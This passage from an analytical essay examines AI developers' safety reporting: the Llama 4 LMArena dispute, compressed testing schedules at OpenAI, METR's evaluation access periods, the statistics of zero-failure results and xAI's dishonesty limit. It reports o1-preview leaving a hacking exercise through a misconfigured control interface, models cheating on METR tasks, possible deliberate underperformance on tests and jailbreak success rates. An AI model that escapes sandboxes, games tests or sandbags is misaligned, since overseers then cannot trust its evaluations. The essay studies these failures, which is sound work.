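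In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this private testing was. They combined several datasets covering about two million comparisons and 243 models. To find the private variants, they collected about 5,800 random comparisons between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about which model they were. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and ten to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included LMArena's separate ranking for image tasks. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

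Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores, so they did not show how many points Meta gained by testing so many, or even that it chose the highest-rated one. To estimate the possible gain, they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, where several of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of one model, without telling LMArena, and the copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

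LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the differences between the identical copies' ratings were within the expected statistical noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a company can exploit this noise if it may test several copies and report the best one.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. They write in a summary box that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objected that their simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants are equal in quality, LMArena's figure is much more plausible, since the simple calculation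 above would give about 14 points. Singh and colleagues allowed the variants to differ in quality, so the larger gains in their simulation would include some real improvement.

LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If a company chooses a variant after 2,000 votes and LMArena then collects 6,000 more, the inflation shrinks to a quarter of its original size, for example from 16 points to 4. But at the time, LMArena announced a privately tested model's rating once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from before its release. A company will usually advertise that early score, and few readers return months later to see the corrected one.

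More votes would not have solved the main problem with Llama 4, because they would only have produced a more precise rating for a model that nobody could download. The special tuning probably explains much more of the thirty-place gap between the two Mavericks than lucky selection does. The experiment with identical copies suggests that luck may move a model by a few places.

Singh and colleagues called the permission to test many variants an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Willison had mentioned a documented policy on anonymous testing in April 2024, which supports LMArena's claim that the policy was public. Some companies may still not have known how much testing it allowed. Both sides had a stake in the dispute,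 since Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticises and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

LMArena also claimed that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place, unless LMArena had expected Meta to release that version. LMArena's later policy (LMArena, 2025) restricts the ranking to generally available models. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, LMArena also planned to mark the chosen model's score as "provisional" until that model had received another 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, under which LMArena would publish every private score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

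### Meta's defence

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and described the LMArena entry as a version optimised for chat that "also performs well on LMArena". LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised models, so Meta may not have broken them. But Gabriel did not explain in her statement why Meta used the customised version's score to promote the released one.

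Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions benchmarks use to measure a finished model. Digital Watch's *Meta’s AI benchmarking practices under scrutiny* traced this rumour to a social media post. A model that has seen the questions during training may remember the answers, in which case its score no longer shows how well it would handle new questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because the services running Llama 4 needed several days to get their set-ups right.

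Al-Dahle's explanation is plausible for differences between services that ran the same downloaded model. It can't account for the whole difference on LMArena, because Meta had entered a different version there. His denial concerned only training on test sets, so it is compatible with everything LMArena established about the experimental version.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the launch with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he conceded the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by not using the same model for every benchmark. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire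 GenAI organization".

LeCun's position at Meta gives his account considerable weight. But he was leaving to found his own company and harshly criticized Meta's new AI leadership, and his quoted remarks don't identify the benchmarks or models. Fortune later wrote that Meta had admitted using unreleased versions tuned for specific tasks to raise its scores. That admission, as Fortune describes it, is broader than Gabriel's April 2025 statement, in which she acknowledged a single chat version.

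It is well established that Meta tuned a version of Maverick to please human voters, advertised its score and released a different version without making the difference clear. LMArena, the comparisons it published and Meta's own descriptions all support this. It is a strong inference that Meta tuned the model specifically to climb the ranking, since LMArena measures human preference. LeCun's claim about several benchmarks is credible but needs more detail. The public evidence doesn't establish that Meta trained on test sets or picked the best of 27 private trials by score, so both remain allegations.

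### What Meta published about safety

The announcement's section on safeguards mainly describes methods. Meta filtered the training data and added safety examples in post-training. It also offered developers separate programs such as Llama Guard, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. For red teaming, Meta used human experts and a new automated system called GOAT, which imitates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of a conversation. Meta said GOAT helped it find weaknesses faster but did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

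The only figures in this part of the announcement concern political bias. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often. These figures don't measure whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The model card did little to fill the gap. It had only about a page on severe risks and gave less detail about the results of red teaming than about the carbon footprint of training. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which grades what AI developers disclose, quotes the card's estimate that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

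*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the published material, advises readers to separate the marketing claims in Meta's announcement, including the LMArena score of 1417, from the benchmark tables in the model card. The same caution applies to safety claims. At launch, "Maverick" could refer to at least three things: the experimental version on LMArena, the model that developers could download, and the assistant built with Llama 4 in WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta didn't say in the announcement which of these its red teamers had attacked. This matters because a developer who downloads the model can leave out Llama Guard, while a user of Meta's apps gets whatever safeguards Meta has put around the model.

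A safety result should therefore come with the exact name and date of the version tested, the safeguards that were active, and a plain statement of whether the public can use that version. The last item is essential because many readers thought Meta's LMArena score was for the released product, even though Meta had labeled the entry "experimental." Outsiders can discover such a mistake within days by rerunning the test if the model is downloadable, but they may never discover it if the company keeps the model on its own servers or the test requires dangerous material.

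Companies should also disclose how many versions they tested, because picking the best version can distort safety scores in the same way as ratings. Suppose 27 checkpoints each give an unsafe answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and the company tests each one on 500 prompts. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the best checkpoint's measured failure rate will on average be about 3%. A company that chooses that checkpoint and publishes its score will understate the failure rate by about two-fifths without altering any results. It can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and publishing the second score.

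## How long the testing took

A launch schedule may not leave enough days to test a chosen checkpoint a second time. OpenAI called its safety testing of both GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.5 "extensive" but did not say how many days it took. To find out, a reader has to combine outside testers' reports, the dates in system cards, and what employees tell journalists.

### Working out the dates

The best evidence is a dated log by the testers. METR published one for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR writes that the evaluation "took place over two weeks", but according to the log it had the final checkpoint for only a week before it sent OpenAI a draft report. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On the 11th it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that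 checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent the draft report on the 14th.

The results in the report date from after the warning about the bug, except where METR refers to an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about three working days to collect the main results for its draft, though it may have added more before publishing the report on 19 November. The first week was still useful, because METR looked for faulty tasks using failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven. But a reader who knew only about the two weeks would overestimate how long METR spent on its main results.

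The dates to look for are when the tester first got access, when they received the version that the results describe, when testing ended, and when the model launched. Working days are also worth counting, since a week of access usually contains only five. The number of people testing matters just as much, but companies and testers rarely publish it.

A tester's log deserves more trust than the other evidence, because the tester knows when it got access and the company would object to a wrong date. But the log isn't fully independent. METR evaluated both Codex‑Max and GPT‑5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the reports. METR (2026) writes that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A date in such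 a report is probably right, but a missing date is harder to interpret, because either side may have wanted it left out or nobody may have thought to include it.

System cards are fairly reliable for dates that the outside testers could contradict, but companies often give only the dates of a whole testing campaign. OpenAI (2024) writes in the card for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, that red teamers had access to various snapshots from early August to mid-September 2024. That is about six weeks, but the outside tester METR had o1-preview itself for less than a week. In a list of published testing periods, miclchen points out that a tester who gets access seven days before a launch may not have seven days to evaluate the model.

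Press accounts are often the only evidence about a company's internal tests. Their sources are usually anonymous, may be unhappy with the company, and may have seen only part of its work. These accounts are strongest when the company confirms the facts and disputes only what they mean, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o.

### The week before GPT‑4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article also carried by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT‑4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol, the Preparedness Framework, to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. GPT‑4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. Employees complained about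 the schedule. They expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated the protocol as an afterthought.

Before the tests began, OpenAI invited its employees to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the product. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that the company had arranged the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

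A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the newspaper OpenAI's side. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had realised in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested.

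The team also began "dry runs" a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The team member said top executives fully supported the team, and he did not think it had skimped on the tests. But he described the process as intense and said that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

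OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its staff. She said that, to comply with the White House commitments, OpenAI had conducted "extensive internal and external" tests and held back some multimedia features while it continued its safety work. She also said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

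Both sides agree that the testing took a week, so that is about as well established as a press account can make it. They disagree on whether a week was enough. The dry runs and the fallback make OpenAI's case stronger than the story of the party suggests, because the company could expect to launch something on 13 May whatever the tests showed. But this also meant that if the tests had gone badly, OpenAI would have launched a different version on the same date. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is a worse sign than the party, because that group had to judge what the results meant.

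The one-week schedule probably didn't lead to a wrong rating for the gravest risks, because GPT‑4o's scores in all four categories were well below High, the level that would have stopped the launch. But the team member didn't defend the schedule as good practice, and said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

Held's word "extensive" can be accurate about the work as a whole, since outside red teamers had started more than two months before the launch. But OpenAI compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week, and it relied on those tests when it said that GPT‑4o did not score above Medium. Someone who read only that the testing was extensive could not have known that OpenAI ran its most serious tests in the least time.

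### What the lawsuits add

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that Altman moved up the deadline for GPT‑4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". PPC Land reports that the complaint also alleges he chose 13 May because Google planned to launch a Gemini model the next day, and that this cut months of planned evaluation to seven days. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint further alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who had demanded more time for red teaming.

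Later suits repeat much of this. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes a group of November 2025 complaints that give the same account of the Google deadline. Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also quote the remark about the party. They attribute it to an employee, whereas the Washington Post described the speaker only as a person familiar with the matter.

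These allegations go further than the Washington Post's report that testers compressed the evaluations into a week. The Post did not report that OpenAI had planned to spend months on them or that Altman had personally overruled anyone. The plaintiffs may have other evidence for both claims. But if "months of safety testing" means all the safety work on GPT‑4o, the claim is hard to reconcile with red teaming that began in March.

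The compressed tests also did not cover the kind of harm at issue in most of these cases. They dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and another month of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT‑4o would answer a suicidal teenager. A different argument in the Raine case fits the harm better. According to Tech Policy Press, the plaintiffs infer from the GPT‑5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT‑4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. If that is right, more time on the same tests would not have helped much.

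The *Madison Askins Complaint* (July 2026), prompted by a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the "days and months" before the shooting. The Financial Times had reported on such a reduction in April 2025.

### The Financial Times report

Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that they had "just days" to evaluate new models. They said they would normally have had several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a trade-press article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week. Testers of GPT‑4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months, and they found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. One person then testing o3 complained that OpenAI had been more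 thorough when the technology mattered less.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework. None of these replies gives the number of days spent on testing, so they neither confirm nor refute the main claim.

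Eight sources are a good basis for a press report, especially as some worked outside the company. But the comparison with GPT‑4 somewhat exaggerates the change. GPT‑4 was much stronger than earlier models, and its testers had to invent many of their methods. By o3, OpenAI had tests from o1 and o3-mini and knew fairly well where to look for problems. METR also had longer than "days", spending about three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, according to miclchen. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR still called this "a relatively short time" and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

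The finding about GPT‑4's first two months is harder to dismiss. If testers found some dangerous abilities only in the third month, they would have missed them by stopping after a week. OpenAI can now test for those abilities from the first day, but the next model may have others that nobody has a test for yet.

### How long METR had

METR has tested more of OpenAI's models than most outside organisations, so its access periods form the best available series. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports by date. METR received access to GPT‑5 four weeks before release, the longest period in the series.

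| Model | METR's report | Access or testing time | Approximate working days | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Early version from 26 August; o1-preview from 3 to 9 September | 10 in all, 5 with o1-preview | OpenAI |
| GPT‑4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | "15 days" (OpenAI) or "three weeks" (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
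| GPT‑5 | 7 August 2025 | Access for four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | 15 | METR, miclchen |
| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 November to the draft of 14 November | 9, of which 3 after the bug warning | METR |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | METR |

The two figures for o3 may well describe the same period, because three weeks contain 15 working days. The table doesn't include GPT‑4o, which METR began testing only after its launch.

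METR's evaluation of o1-preview is the clearest example of what a tester can't find out in a few days. METR wanted an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, since only an upper limit can rule out a dangerous ability. It started with a basic agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through a task step by step. With this agent, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market and had trouble using the tools and reacting to feedback. After METR did a modest amount of work to adapt the agent, such as having it choose among several options at each step, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in METR's tests.

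METR then ran out of time. According to OpenAI's system card, METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the period it had. A little work had raised the score considerably, and the model's plans and reasoning looked strong. Many of the remaining failures seemed fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion reflected a fundamental limitation of the model. When scores are still rising as access ends, the last score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Another week might have shown that the improvement had stopped, which would have been reassuring, or that it continued.

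OpenAI deserves credit for printing this in its own card, published three days after METR stopped testing. It launched o1-preview the same day, based on its own evaluations. It also didn't state how long those evaluations took, mentioning only "a final sweep" before launch. The launch came four months after GPT‑4o's and two months after Held promised more time. Her promise concerned OpenAI's internal process, so METR's five working days don't show that the company broke it, but they don't suggest a more relaxed schedule either.

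More time helped METR evaluate GPT‑5. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said greater access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models" (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*). Part of the improvement came from the kind of access. METR could have an AI system review GPT‑5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Getting such answers also takes time. For Codex‑Max, METR sent its questions on 5 November and had replies to the most critical ones on 10 November, halfway through the evaluation.

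Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen. A voluntary standard called AEF‑1 gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF‑1, so outside testers helped decide how much time they should get. METR had access to GPT‑5 for about 20 business days before the release, longer than for any other model in the table whose dates are known. The shorter periods don't put OpenAI in breach of the code, which dates only from July 2025. A single tester's access period also doesn't show how long all the evaluations took together.

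### What automation can and cannot shorten

OpenAI argues in its defence that automated tests do in days what once took months, and the argument has some merit. Human red teamers have already written thousands of difficult prompts, and a company can run them on a new model overnight. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT‑4.5 instead of new human red teaming, because it judged that the prompts were still hard enough to be useful. The scores support this, as GPT‑4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only 51% of one set and 46% of another. Automated attacks can also be effective. When a program kept rewriting refused requests to get the model to comply, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

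How much time this saves depends on how much of the work machines can do. Suppose an evaluation takes T days, machines can do a share f of the work, and they do it s times faster than before. The new length is

(1 − f)T + fT/s.

If an evaluation takes 20 days and machines can do half of the work ten times faster, it will take 11 days. Even with infinitely fast machines, it would take 10. Automation alone could cut six months to one week only if machines took over at least 96% of the original work. That is conceivable if GPT‑4's testers spent much of their time waiting or building tools, but nobody has published what share of their time this took, and several parts of the work still need people.

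Running more tests at once doesn't replace elicitation, because each round of elicitation depends on the result of the last. With o1-preview, METR's staff had to notice that the model was handling its tools badly, guess why, change the agent and try again.

Somebody also has to read what the model did. METR used an automated monitor to search 385 runs by Codex‑Max for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff read them and judged 14 to be real cases. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The monitor saved METR from reading more than 350 transcripts, but about half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.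 METR also examined 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning, and hoped to do the same for all its main tests in future.

Reading the runs mattered far more with GPT‑5.6 Sol. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a very large margin of error. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A program that only recorded which tasks the model passed would have produced the highest estimate within minutes.

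OpenAI described a similar problem in its card for o1-preview. In one hacking exercise, the target machine failed to start because of a bug. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test, used it to start a new copy of the target with an added command, and read the secret string from the logs. This counted as a success under the scoring rule. Someone had to read the log of the attempt to see that the model had gone outside the exercise, which is more worrying than solving it would have been.

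Trials with human experts are also slow, because the experts need time to use the model and think about its answers, even if the company books them in advance and rehearses, as OpenAI did for GPT‑4o. Scientists who tried o1-preview noticed that it sometimes left out safety information, such as explosion hazards, or suggested unsuitable chemical containers. An automated test for refusals would not have covered these problems. Assembling the experts takes time too. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, said reducing the risks of these systems can require specialists from dozens of fields, and he considered wider access for outsiders even more important than more time.

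Finally, when testers find faults, the developer has to fix them and test again. Automation is most useful here, because repeating an automated test takes little work. OpenAI first ran its hacking tests on a near-final o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones. It repeated them on the final version and got 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI kept the model's cyber rating at Low, but without the rerun it would have relied on scores that were much too low. The rerun needed only computing time, but people would have had to work out why the scores had jumped and whether other abilities had improved in the same way.

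Heidecke's claim of a "good balance" is therefore most plausible for a model that closely resembles its predecessor and scores far below every threshold. Old prompts are a poor way to look for new problems, so the claim is least plausible for a model with new abilities. OpenAI advertised GPT‑4.5's warmth and emotional intelligence, but the prompts it reused to test the model came from the red teaming of the reasoning model o3-mini and the report-writing tool deep research.

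### Testing periods stated in 2026

Companies still publish testing periods only occasionally. miclchen compiled a list of them with help from an AI system and spot-checked it. The list includes only models with a stated or approximate period, two of them from 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 from 2 to 9 April, a period with six weekdays.

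The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with it, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining is probably the right response when time is short. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision, but a company that lists its outside testers without their conclusions could make a case like this look like an endorsement.

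METR reports that it had access to GPT‑5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning, and a version it calls "railfree". Unlike its report on Codex‑Max, this one gives no access dates. METR also doubts that a longer test of the same kind would settle its main worry, that future models may learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. It considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR now proposes to examine incidents inside the companies and to study whether training might suppress evidence of worse problems.

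Even less is known about how long testing took for Google, Meta and xAI. METR's list of reports, which runs to September 2026, has no partnership evaluations of their models. METR evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4 in the summer of 2025, but its progress report gives no access dates. miclchen's list has no entries for Meta or xAI and one for Google, whose outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. OpenAI's card for o1-preview gives the dates METR received each version and the date it stopped, in two sentences. Other developers could publish the same information without revealing anything about how their models work.

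## Whether the results support the conclusion

A company can test the right version of a model for months, report every number correctly, and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support. Suppose the worry is that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. To support a conclusion about that risk, the company has to choose a test that a dangerous model would pass and decide, before seeing any scores, which score would count as dangerous. It then has to try hard to make the model do well, run enough attempts, and hold back the launch or add safeguards if the score is too high.

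| Step | Sign in a safety report that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Threshold set beforehand | The company places the model below a level of concern but gives no figure for that level |
| Test that measures the danger | Multiple-choice scores are the only support for a claim about practical help |
| Adequate elicitation | One attempt per task, missing tools, or many failures caused by formatting |
| Enough trials | A failure rate of 0% without the number of attempts |
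| Rule for stopping the launch | A score above the limit, followed by reasons why it doesn't matter |

Most tests for severe risks are meant to rule a danger out. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic explained that real computer systems run more complex software than the programs in its hacking puzzles, so a model that can't break into the puzzle programs is unlikely to be much help in a real attack. A low score is therefore reassuring. If the model scores high, the test can no longer rule the danger out, though the model may still fail at real attacks. The company then needs a harder test or has to treat the model as dangerous.

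### Scores without a pass mark

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI had run four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting on o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test could barely measure further improvement, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, the threshold for High. It didn't explain how it knew that o3 hadn't reached that threshold, or what score would have changed its mind.

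Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red teaming, but the only results it gave were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This proves little, because Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4.

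A company can also keep using a test after it stops being informative. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done too well on the company's version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, for the test to rule anything out. Anthropic didn't repeat this in its report on the more capable Claude 4 models, and wrote only that they were below the threshold. A reader can discover such a change only by comparing the new report with the previous one.

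These models may well have been safe to release, and Stein-Perlman himself thought Google's scores on hacking were low enough to suggest they were. Companies can reasonably object that no single benchmark should decide a launch, and that a committee weighing many kinds of evidence will judge better than a fixed cut-off. But a committee can still tell readers which evidence mattered most and what would have changed its decision. Stein-Perlman asked for little more than this and thought it should be easy.

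### Low scores from weak tests

His other complaint was that companies underestimate their models because they don't elicit their full abilities. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, performance on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, but METR had measured 0.51.

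AI Lab Watch presents these as hand-picked bad examples, so they don't show how large the error usually is. Anthropic also noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and there may be a good reason for the difference. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities even with the better set-up, so Meta's conclusion was right, although its tests had not justified it.

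More effort may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. xAI admits in its safety framework that a model may then change its behaviour, intentionally or not. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that current assessments of models' alignment are less reliable than system cards make them appear. The models probably know when they are being evaluated, and they could deliberately do badly on tests of the abilities they would need to act covertly. In a safety report, such a low score would look the same as one from a model that lacked the ability.

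### What zero failures can prove

If a company sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the company can truthfully report a failure rate of 0%. If the model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So 300 refusals in a row would be fairly unlikely if the true rate were above 1%, but they are compatible with any lower rate.

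Statisticians call the general form the rule of three. After n attempts without a failure, the highest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is about

3/n.

If a test finds no failures in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives about −np on the left for small p and about −3 on the right. For 300 attempts without a failure, the limit is 1%, or up to 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

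The calculation has several assumptions, and a launch can violate all of them:

- **The attempts are independent.** If the company made its 300 prompts by rewording ten basic requests, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, it has in effect only ten attempts. The limit is then about 26%.
- **The test prompts resemble real ones.** Someone who wants dangerous help will keep rewording a request until one version works, and may then share it. The average failure rate on a fixed list says little about such a person.
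- **The scoring catches every failure.** If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2%.
- **The model and its safeguards stay the same.** A new round of training makes the earlier count less relevant.

xAI's cards illustrate the second assumption. Its refusal test contains several thousand prompts in six languages, and Grok 4 answered only 0% or 1% of the harmful ones, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Yet when the writer asked Grok 4 directly for procedures for making a nerve agent, the model complied. (It stopped doing so within about a week.) He suspected that the test contained only requests in which the user openly states a wish to do harm. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company then disclosed that an error had restricted the earlier tests to the English prompts. With all six languages, the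 two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% of the harmful requests. The increase may partly reflect differences between the models, but a reader of the earlier cards would have assumed that the low rates held for every language tested.

Rounding can hide failures as well. xAI reports an answer rate of 0.00 for one version of Grok 4.1 when users try to get around its refusals. It doesn't give the number of attempts, and a rate of almost five answers per thousand attempts would still round to 0.00.

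### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI adopted a risk management framework with a numerical limit that a model has to meet before release, which many safety frameworks lack. xAI (2025) promised to keep a model's dishonesty rate below one half on MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test with 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting, and compares the two answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

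xAI used this limit for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk. The test measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, and a model with secret goals of its own could simply answer honestly while being tested. The limit is also more lenient than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions but answered honestly on only 14%. The first objection seems right. Willingness to lie for an employer is a real fault in a product, but a model that told the truth about mammoths could still be dangerous.

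The number did at least let outsiders check whether xAI kept to it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for that model. xAI released it anyway, explaining that the model was for programming, that it didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, and that the result therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also rated the overall risk as low because the model knew less about weapons and hacking than Grok 4.

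This explanation has some merit, since a weaker model can do less harm. But xAI made no exception for programming models when it set the limit, and a model that edits files and runs programs arguably has more ways to cause damage than one that only answers in text. xAI also wrote in the framework that the benefits of a release could conceivably outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark, so exceeding the limit never had to stop a launch.

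Grok 4.1 came in just under the limit, at 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the one that doesn't. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of such situations, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so 49% satisfies the rule as written but doesn't show that the model would lie less than half the time on similar questions. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the rate rose. In the text of the card, xAI mentions only that training for honesty reduced lying. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training, but someone who skipped the table would probably conclude that the new model was more honest than the old one.

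xAI's second limit shows how a clear number can still leave room for dispute. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter that screens questions to Grok 4.1 missed 3% of the biology questions when users asked them directly and 20% when they added text designed to fool it. The first figure is below the limit and the second far above it, and xAI doesn't specify which kind of question counts. The model might also refuse many of the questions that get past the filter, but xAI gives no combined figure.

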